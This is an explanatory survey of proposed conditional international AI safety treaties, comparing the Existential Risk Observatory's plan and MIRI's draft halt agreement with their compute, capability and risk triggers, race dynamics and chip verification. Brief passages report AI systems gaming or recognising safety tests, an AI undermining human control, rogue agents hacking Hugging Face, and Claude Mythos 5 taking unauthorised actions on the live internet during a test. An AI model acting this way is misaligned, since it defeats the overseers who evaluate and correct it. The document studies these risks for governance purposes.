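# Proposals for a conditional international AI safety treaty

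## What a conditional AI treaty is and why states might want one

A conditional AI safety treaty is a proposed international agreement in which states would promise to stop developing more capable AI if a specified condition is met. The condition might be that testing reveals a dangerous ability, or that government experts find the risk has become too high. No such treaty exists yet, but since 2023 researchers and campaigners have drafted several versions, along with related proposals for an immediate stop. Their main worry is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks.

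Three proposals show the range of designs. The Existential Risk Observatory would have AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) judge when the risk is unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, would halt large training runs from the start. The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want governments themselves to decide which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit everywhere.

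A treaty binds the states that ratify it, called its parties, and they usually have to pass laws that bind the companies on their territory in order to comply. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a full draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, which gives an idea of what parties might promise. Each party would forbid AI systems above a set size, whether civilian or military. It would also report where its large concentrations of advanced chips are, rehearse an emergency plan for stopping a training run, and negotiate over letting independent evaluators investigate inside its borders. The treaty would take effect 60 days after two states had ratified it, and a party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

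The ban in that draft would apply from the first day. In a conditional treaty, the main duty, to stop, takes effect only when a trigger is met. Until then, the parties only have to prepare, for example by testing models, sharing the results and making sure they can stop if they have to.

An earlier version of the idea was aimed at companies. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) urged the major AI companies to make "if-then" commitments as a stopgap until regulation was ready. Each company would name in advance the safety measures it would take if particular dangerous capabilities appeared in its systems. For governments, the paper recommended rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones, and the power to halt development in response to worrying capabilities. Part of the appeal was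 political, since people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on a rule that takes effect only if the advance is fast. A conditional treaty applies the same reasoning between states. It also has the same weakness, because it depends on somebody noticing the milestone in time.

### Three kinds of trigger

How much warning a treaty gives depends on what its trigger measures: training compute, tested capability or estimated risk.

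Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The total is the number of chips multiplied by their speed in FLOP per second and by the running time in seconds. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so 16 of them would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a figure that appears in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A thousand of them would need about 12 days.

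A regulator can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because the calculation needs only the number of chips, their speed and the training time. Inspectors can check the figure by monitoring the chips. This is MIRI's main argument for compute limits. A system's capabilities become known only after training, when a dangerous system may already exist and be impossible to contain.

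Compute is only a rough measure of danger, though. Better data and algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of operations, and further training or more computation during use can add abilities that the original figure does not reflect. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and thinks the recent pace is much faster. Even at the threefold rate, a developer who stayed within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could, after two years, build a model that would once have required 9 × 10²⁴. Governments could also dispute how to count operations. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do much of their training in shorter number formats, which a government reading the definition literally could leave out of its total.

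A capability threshold measures what a system can do in tests, such as break into computers, deceive its overseers, or copy itself to other machines. These abilities are much closer to what governments fear. But testers need a model to test, so results come during training at the earliest, and they can overstate or understate what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that failed a test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training, and an advanced model might behave differently under evaluation.

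The opposite error is to treat a high test score as proof of real danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), describes an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that being able to answer questions about biology does not necessarily make a model able to help a novice build a biological weapon. Righetti would start from evidence that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon, and work backwards to practical tests. Persuasive evidence matters a good deal for a treaty because a government that has invested heavily in AI will look for reasons to doubt the test. But such a trial is slow, which reduces how much warning governments get.

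Estimated risk is a judgement of how likely serious harm is, and how bad it would be, given the model's abilities, its safeguards and who can access it. Governments can attempt an estimate at any time, even before training, but Bengio and colleagues call rigorous risk assessment for the most advanced models an open challenge. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others have proposed a framework that defines risk levels in words. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above the "tolerable" level, and nobody could go above the "unacceptable" level until adequate controls exist. Because these levels have no numbers attached, experts can disagree in good faith about where a model falls, and governments can dispute its level in bad faith.

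Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues would put it on developers, who would have to show that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Under that rule, work would stop if the evidence was inconclusive. If inspectors instead had to prove that a model is dangerous, work would continue in such cases, which will be common given the state of the tests.

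A treaty can use more than one of these measures. Most proposals use compute to pick out the models that deserve closer scrutiny. Scholefield and colleagues call this an "initial filter", a phrase they borrow from the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler.

### The early compute limits

The early proposals set their first compute limit between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues list four: Miotti and Wasil's draft, a treaty text by Tolga Bilge, a plan by Robert Trager and others, and a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI (2024). The gap looks smaller when one considers what each limit would trigger.

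| Proposal or law | Line (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Developers must show that they follow safeguards; a ban starts at 10²⁴ |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may develop models; a ban for everyone starts at 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ | Developers need a licence |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | No training unless developers can guarantee safety |
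| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Providers have extra duties; no ban |

The compute threshold at which an ordinary company would have to stop varies a hundredfold, from 10²³ for Bilge to 10²⁴ for Miotti and Wasil and 10²⁵ for PauseAI. Trager and others would let a licensed company continue. PauseAI's rule would also cover a model, regardless of compute, if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or if its developers expected its capabilities to exceed those of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

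The EU has a threshold set in law, but crossing it does not halt a model's development. It places a general-purpose model in the class with "systemic risk", whose providers have further obligations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those obligations by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments to the AI Act this year postponed some other parts but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

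Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission could change it without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

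A compute threshold meant to single out the few most advanced models becomes too low as ordinary training runs grow, which is why France and Germany have pushed to raise the European one. Treaty drafters have the opposite problem, because a limit meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach becomes too high as developers learn to get that ability from less compute. Miotti therefore expects to lower the treaty limits over time and provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review them.

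### Why one state's promise depends on another's

PauseAI thinks individual countries should halt AI development on their own, but it does not expect any country to risk its competitive advantage for long if others carry on. Scholefield and colleagues give two more reasons for an international agreement. AI hardware comes from a global supply chain, so checking compliance will probably take cooperation between countries, and harm from AI crosses borders. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a *Financial Times* report from November that the EU is renewing its push for a global AI pact. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warned that incidents such as rogue OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, are often international and likely to recur.

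A small example shows why competitive pressure is the hard part. Two states each choose to halt or race. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better outcome for that state.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B halts, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by halting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by halting. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B reasons the same way. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises to halt does not help, because each state gains by breaking its own.

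Now suppose both governments come to fear that a state racing alone would lose control of what it builds, so racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. If B halts, A gets 3 by halting and 2 by racing, so mutual halting is now stable. But if B races, A still gets 1 by racing and 0 by halting, so mutual racing is stable too. Which outcome occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. If A thinks B will halt with probability *p*, halting is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Halting is better only if *p* is above one half. A government could therefore be fully convinced of the danger and still race if it thought its rival would probably race.

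In these terms, a conditional treaty is a bet that by the time the trigger comes, governments will value racing alone at closer to 2 than to 4. A government that still values racing alone at 4 will have little reason to keep its promise to stop, apart from any penalties the other parties can impose. Even at 2, each government needs assurance that the other will stop too. Verification provides this by letting states check that others are keeping the agreement. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have states track AI chips and their use so that they don't have to trust each other blindly.

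Research on AI races supports the general logic. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The enmity *e* measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

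If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, *n* teams settle on a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or on full safety where that formula gives 1 or more. No team gains by changing its level alone. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose *s* = ½ and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the enmity between the two teams is halved, they take full precautions. Teams in this model can choose how careful to be but cannot choose to halt, so the model supports the reasoning in the two-state example but provides no evidence for its payoffs. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements when the race is particularly dangerous.

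Their strangest result is that two fully hostile teams are more likely to cause a disaster if they learn each other's capabilities. The chance rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Verifying a halt need not create this problem, since an inspector can check whether a state has stopped without revealing how good its models are, and compliance is what A and B were unsure about. The worry applies more to treaties with a capability threshold, where somebody has to test each side's best models and share the results. Until the treaty is triggered, each government would also learn from those results how close the race is.

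## The Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory is a nonprofit based in the Netherlands. Its director, Otto Barten, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* magazine on 15 November 2024. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with human-like cognition, might be only a few years away, and that the two usual responses to its dangers, alignment and an immediate pause, were inadequate.

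Alignment means making an AI system act according to human values. Barten objected that alignment research has moved much more slowly than AI itself, and that people disagree about which values a superintelligence should have. Even solving alignment might not be enough, because one friendly AI does not necessarily stop somebody else's unfriendly one. In a discussion under the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, he argued that if many groups can build very powerful AI, one of them will eventually build a dangerous system, by malice or by accident. Aligned AI then helps only if it can defeat the dangerous one, and few people have studied whether it could. A treaty that kept anyone from building the dangerous system would avoid the problem.

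Barten's doubts about an immediate pause were mostly political. He thought AGI might still be a long way off, and that AI does a lot of good in the meantime. But a breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might lead to AGI after only a few months of training, which would leave no time to negotiate. He therefore wanted states to sign a treaty now that would require them to stop later.

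Under his plan, once AI came too close to loss of control, each party would halt any potentially unsafe training within its borders. Existing AI could continue, as could narrow systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling or finding new medicines. Developers could even continue with more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of their model was below, "say, 0.002% per year". AI safety institutes would decide when AI was too close to loss of control, because they know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of the companies. Barten admitted that this judgement would remain difficult.

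He also wrote that all current AI was far below the dangerous level. That is much harder to assume now. Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) describes researchers and industry leaders who think the risk of losing control is urgent enough to justify slowing development soon.

### From an article to a treaty outline

In March 2025, Scholefield, Barten and colleagues turned the idea into a list of provisions. These would ideally cover private and public developers, and military and civilian models.

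The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, which they could supplement with other measures. Only models above the threshold would be audited. The institutes or other public bodies would test these models during training, at intervals the institutes approved. The testers would have access to some or all of a model's inner workings, not just its answers. The institutes would have to be convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk. They could also require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a set level.

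Accredited private auditors could examine the developer itself. They would check its security, since someone who stole a model could remove its safety filters. They would also check how it manages risk and whether it has a "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture at nuclear plants by visiting them, reading their procedures and interviewing staff.

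Because some developers might not come forward, cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. States would also trace chips through customs and financial records, look for data centres remotely, and carry out inspections, both routinely and on suspicion. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. Unlike Bilge or Miotti and Wasil, Scholefield and colleagues make no exception for an international laboratory.

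Loss of control was the article's only trigger for a pause. In the paper, malicious use and other malfunctions can also lead to one, so an obedient model that helped someone build a biological weapon could be enough. The paper omits the 0.002% limit and the explicit exemption for narrow AI, although it is concerned with general-purpose models. In May 2025, Barten described a further condition in *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), an episode of the London Futurists podcast. Parties would pause dangerous training runs if the risk was close and nobody had conclusively solved alignment. Solving alignment, which he had declined to rely on, could therefore end the pause.

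The paper leaves a lot undecided. It gives no figure for the compute threshold and lets the institutes decide how to count compute, including whether to add what a developer uses after the initial training. It doesn't define "unacceptable" risk or give a rule for ending a pause. It also has no procedure for resolving disagreements between institutes, although each may be able to test only the models made in its own country and would have to accept the others' results. The burden of proof is unclear because the institutes must be convinced that a model is safe enough, but the duty to pause applies when they determine that it is not. Inconclusive tests would meet neither condition.

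Barten has accepted that others will have to fill in many details, including when to pause. An essay titled *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* defends this vagueness because countries never start negotiating a major treaty with all the details settled. That defence is reasonable for the compute threshold, which negotiators can bargain over, but it works less well for the trigger. On the podcast, Barten argued that governments which doubt AI will become dangerous have no rational reason to refuse, because they expect the condition never to be met. But they would have to accept audits and inspections from the start. They would also risk having to halt because of a mistaken finding, and a vaguer trigger would give them more reason to worry about that.

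### The 0.002% limit

In the article, Barten called 0.002% a year, or 1 in 50,000, the safety threshold "we accept for nuclear reactors". The paper instead cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, a limit five times as high.

Core damage is also a much smaller disaster than the one Barten has in mind. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted, but the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. If losing control of an AI system killed everyone, a risk of 0.002% would mean 160,000 expected deaths a year (8 billion × 0.00002) from a single model. The limit also applies to each model separately, so fifty models at the limit, with independent risks, would together carry a risk of about 0.1% a year, or about 1% over a decade.

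Whatever the right number is, a developer would have to show that its model met it. Suppose it tried to do so simply by running the model and waiting. If the chance of failure in any year is *p*, the chance of *n* years without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true risk is below *p*, the developer needs enough trouble-free years for that chance to fall to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small.

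Statisticians call this the rule of three. For *p* = 0.00002, it gives about 150,000 model-years without a failure, or 150 years of running a thousand equally risky models. Even the looser reactor goal would take 30,000 model-years. Running millions of copies of one model for a short time would not solve the problem, because the copies share the same flaws and might all fail in the same circumstances. It would also mean deploying the model widely before knowing whether it was safe to build.

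Reactor engineers can't wait that long either, so they calculate the risk from failure rates they can measure separately. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 50 years and its backup generators fail once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 50,000 years, which is 0.002% a year. By the rule of three, 3,000 successful starts in a row would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the generators fail no more than once in 1,000 attempts.

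Nobody can yet do this for loss of control. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, is an example of a developer's current argument. It concerns misalignment, where a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. The report states its main claims in words, such as that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely". For some supporting claims, it uses only the weaker "somewhat unlikely".

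If a disaster required several independent failures, each with a 10% chance, it would take five of them to bring the total probability below 0.002%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken several of its claims at once. A developer could put a number on such an argument, but the number would mostly reflect the judgement of whoever chose the probabilities.

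### Who could judge the trigger today

Like Bengio and colleagues, Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations cannot certify a model as safe, partly because testers cannot foresee every way it might do harm. They quote the UK's institute saying the same. Eighteen months later, Cotra still saw no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests.

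METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, recently attempted something close to the job Barten would give the institutes. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact any of it.

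Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a problem for a treaty triggered by a finding of danger, because the main reason for thinking models safe will disappear as they improve, and the tests may not detect the change.

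In November, after getting much more access, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Under a treaty, whether such a finding stopped work would depend on who bore the burden of proof.

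More access did not settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Such redactions would be a serious obstacle between states. If an American institute asked China to halt, or a Chinese institute asked the United States, the government receiving the request would want to see this kind of evidence.

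The institutes would also need more power than they had when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, because developers reported to them voluntarily. The UK and US institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so public audits were at least feasible. China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

Since then the US Commerce Department has renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2025 it told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control is much harder to demonstrate in advance.

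The UK body, now called the AI Security Institute, was still testing leading models in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the institute reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and were running it without its cyber safeguards. An institute that tests for loss of control therefore needs secure facilities as well as legal powers, because the test itself could cause harm.

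A commenter on *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an online repost of the article, asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to be able to stop. Barten's remarks on the podcast partly answer this. He hopes that AI will improve gradually and become more obviously dangerous, so that the public and experts grow more cautious in time. He concedes that very fast progress would be quite dangerous, but fast progress was his own reason for wanting a treaty ready in advance. If a few months of training might produce AGI, the institutes would have to test often enough to catch a dangerous model partway through training. MIRI wants to halt first rather than depend on such testing.

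### Why the US and China come first

Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty can work only if the US and China both join. The two countries are in the clearest race, so neither is likely to stop without the other. Barten made the case again in the *South China Morning Post* in 2025, just after trade talks between the two countries had led to large temporary tariff cuts. He urged Xi Jinping and Donald Trump to use the opening to sign a conditional treaty. He argued that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek that January had shown that Chinese firms were close behind the American leaders despite US restrictions on chip exports. He wanted to bring China into the existing network of safety institutes, which had left it out. He also wanted the two countries to govern computing power on equal terms, replacing the controls the US had imposed by itself.

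In the *Time* article, Barten wrote that concern about AI among people close to Trump gave him hope. A commenter on the repost replied that Trump's circle mostly wanted the US to build AGI before China. Barten largely agreed, but said that taking AGI seriously is often a first step towards worrying about its risks. He acknowledged that it could also increase the risks.

Barten expects the rest of the world to follow once the two have signed. He reasons that the most powerful countries would then have an interest in checking each other and making sure nobody else built uncontrollable AI. A commenter on the repost asked how exactly this would work.

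The first half of the claim is convincing, because a government that has stopped its own companies has a strong reason to check that its rival has done the same. The second half is weaker, because wanting to stop other countries does not give a government the means to do it. Each power might also prefer to leave the cost of sanctions to the other, or to overlook what a close ally was doing.

When the podcast's hosts pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread despite treaties, Barten called non-proliferation more or less a success, since there has been no nuclear war for 70 years. But deterrence might explain that, and the absence of war doesn't show that great powers can stop other states from building a weapon. The US and the Soviet Union backed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since. A similar record might not be good enough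 for AI if, as Barten believes, a single uncontrolled system could be fatal.

His best answer to how a treaty could be enforced is to control the supply chain for advanced chips. These chips depend on a small number of factories and equipment makers, and he gives the example of a single German company that makes the giant mirrors the industry needs. Controlling these companies is much easier than watching every programmer. However, they are spread over many countries, so the United States and China would need other governments to cooperate before they could cut off anyone's chip supply.

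Scholefield and colleagues also suggest incentives to join, and consider trade and a share in the benefits of AI the most promising. They describe a scheme by Trager and others in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with states that did not meet the rules. If the US and China both took part, staying out could be expensive. The restrictions would work best on countries that want to buy or sell AI, and less well on a government determined to build its own, particularly as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

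## MIRI's halting mechanisms and draft agreement

In November 2024, before MIRI drafted a treaty imposing a halt, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of its Technical Governance Team published a report on how states might verify international AI agreements, including a halt. Part of it is relevant to the Existential Risk Observatory's plan, under which each country's institute may have to accept test results from the others. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report, testers could run a model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip, using only code that both sides had approved. They could then confirm that it was the same model the developer had trained or deployed.

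MIRI's *AI governance to avoid extinction* followed in 2025. Of four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, the team preferred an "Off Switch", in which states would build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere and later use them for a coordinated halt. This is close to a conditional treaty. Another 2025 paper, by Peter Barnett, Scher and David Abecassis, covered the technical requirements.

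The next drafts would stop large training runs immediately. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book in which MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a reworked agreement of 15 articles. Its main text appeared again in conference proceedings in July 2026, with the same compute limits.

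### What would stop

The rules would apply from the day the agreement took effect, whatever the models of the time could do.

| Training compute | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned | More than 73 days |
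| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |

The largest cluster that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility is 16 H100s, or other chips of equal power, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full use, these chips together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone with an unregistered cluster of this size could therefore reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the threshold for the ban.

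MIRI counts operations as either their 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. This rule closes the gap that Miotti's draft leaves for shorter number formats.

The 10²³ FLOP threshold is for models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. MIRI accepts that nobody could stop people using these models, so it proposes limiting how much anyone could modify them.

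For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only approved training methods. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to agree in writing before the run could start. The draft doesn't restrict their grounds for refusing, so either could hold up a harmless commercial model over a trade dispute.

### Finding and watching the chips

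Parties would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and register it. Owners could keep their chips. MIRI expects sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find because of their size and power use, and thinks sites with 10,000 would probably be easy to find too. It is unsure about sites with 1,000, and thinks those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. For smaller sites, governments would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting and whistleblowers. In a separate post, MIRI concedes that the 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

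The post *Is a pause enforceable?* introduces an outside comparison of eight verification proposals and raises the possibility that every such policy has a breakdown point, a size below which training runs can't be policed. MIRI says its agreement might reach that point between 16 and 1,000 chips.

New chips are easier to track. Scher estimated in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. MIRI acknowledges that China's own chip industry complicates this.

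Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. Running an existing model requires much less communication between chips than training a new one, so slow cables between clusters could hamper training while still allowing existing models to run. Inspectors could also measure power use, or rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. MIRI relies on on-site inspectors because secure monitoring built into the chips might take another two to five years to develop.

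Some of the missing technology has since advanced. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers describes software that recognises training from a chip's memory and power use without reading the data. Another paper shows that an auditor can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, which leaves less room to hide other work. Both are research results that nobody has yet used between rival states. The same research programme also exposed a weakness: a cheat might spread a large training run over many small clusters. In response, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a limit on the total memory of an unregistered cluster.

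### Why the compute limit needs a research ban

More efficient training weakens the cluster limit as well as the ban. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI cites, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. A 16-chip cluster could then train it in 81 days instead of two years. To keep the two-year delay, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to one after two years. After three years, even a single H100 could train the model in less than two years.

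The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold. Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and got between 16-fold and 60-fold, depending on how it averaged the data. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

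| Yearly efficiency gain | Time on 16 H100s after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 243 days | 81 days |
| 10-fold | 73 days | 7 days |
| 20-fold | 37 days | 2 days |

At the higher rates, the cluster limit would offer very little protection within two years. But these rates apply when companies spend heavily on improving their methods and keep building bigger models. Epoch AI reports evidence that some improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones, so a cap on training might slow the gains. It also attributes much of the progress to better data, including data generated by other models. Existing models would remain available under the agreement, so that source of progress could continue during a halt.

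MIRI would therefore also ban research into more efficient training of general AI, training spread across distant clusters, and better AI chips. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other narrow uses could continue. MIRI worries about sudden gains in efficiency as well as steady ones. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate, and another such advance might come with little warning.

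The research ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because developing a new method might take only a few people and ordinary computers. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred of them are critical, so governments might be able to keep track of many of the critical ones. Inspectors could interview them, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But the home government could sit in on the interviews, which might discourage a researcher from reporting a secret state project. Scher called verification of the ban one of the plan's weak points. He has since examined more than 20 ways to do it, and MIRI singles out whistleblower protection as the easiest to introduce.

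### The case against waiting

MIRI opposes waiting mainly because tests may reveal a danger only after somebody has created it, which is also its main reason for limiting compute. Scher compares waiting to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it is sensible to brake even though the edge may be far away.

Stopping also becomes harder after that point. If a dangerous model already exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, and MIRI expects that to require more invasive monitoring. A model that could do AI research might find ways around the compute limit. Meanwhile chips would spread, and states might build secret data centres.

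These are strong reasons to prepare early and to stop short of the most dangerous models, but they don't establish where the limit should be. MIRI admits that its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available when the agreement begins. It chose a number slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from 2025 that used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and expected the agreement to take effect one or two years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run after two years would be equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP at the old efficiency, or 25 times what DeepSeek-R1 used. By the end of 2027, the limit might therefore fail to keep new models behind the 2025 frontier, as MIRI intended it to.

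The draft's argument about existing models may also be out of date. MIRI allowed people to keep using them because, as of August 2025, they did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. If Anthropic's models have since crossed the early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research, as METR finds plausible, stopping large training runs would leave in use the kind of system MIRI wanted to prevent. The agreement would then need close monitoring of how people use today's models, and MIRI does not know how difficult that would be.

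### What still depends on a finding

The main ban is unconditional, but some further powers depend on evidence. If monitoring of an approved run revealed "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour, the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's staff of experts, could pause that run or a class of runs until it judged them safe. The draft does not define "worrisome". This power to pause runs resembles the Existential Risk Observatory's trigger, but a mistake would matter less because the models would be below the 10²⁴ limit.

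The same body could test new models to see whether the compute limits needed changing. In an emergency, its director could change them for 30 days. After that, the change would lapse unless the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, approved it. Either country could therefore block a risky increase in the limits. Either could also block a reduction, and as training becomes more efficient, an unchanged limit would gradually permit more capable models.

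MIRI does not set fixed conditions for ending the halt. It suggests a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. Meeting these conditions could take decades. The halt would continue if the evidence was inconclusive, a case that the Existential Risk Observatory's plan leaves unresolved.

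### The two-country council and everyone else

MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the point where the leaders stopped, and MIRI says it is unclear how much further away superintelligence would be. Followers might take longer than estimated if they could no longer copy new American and Chinese models or buy chips, although falling training costs would help them.

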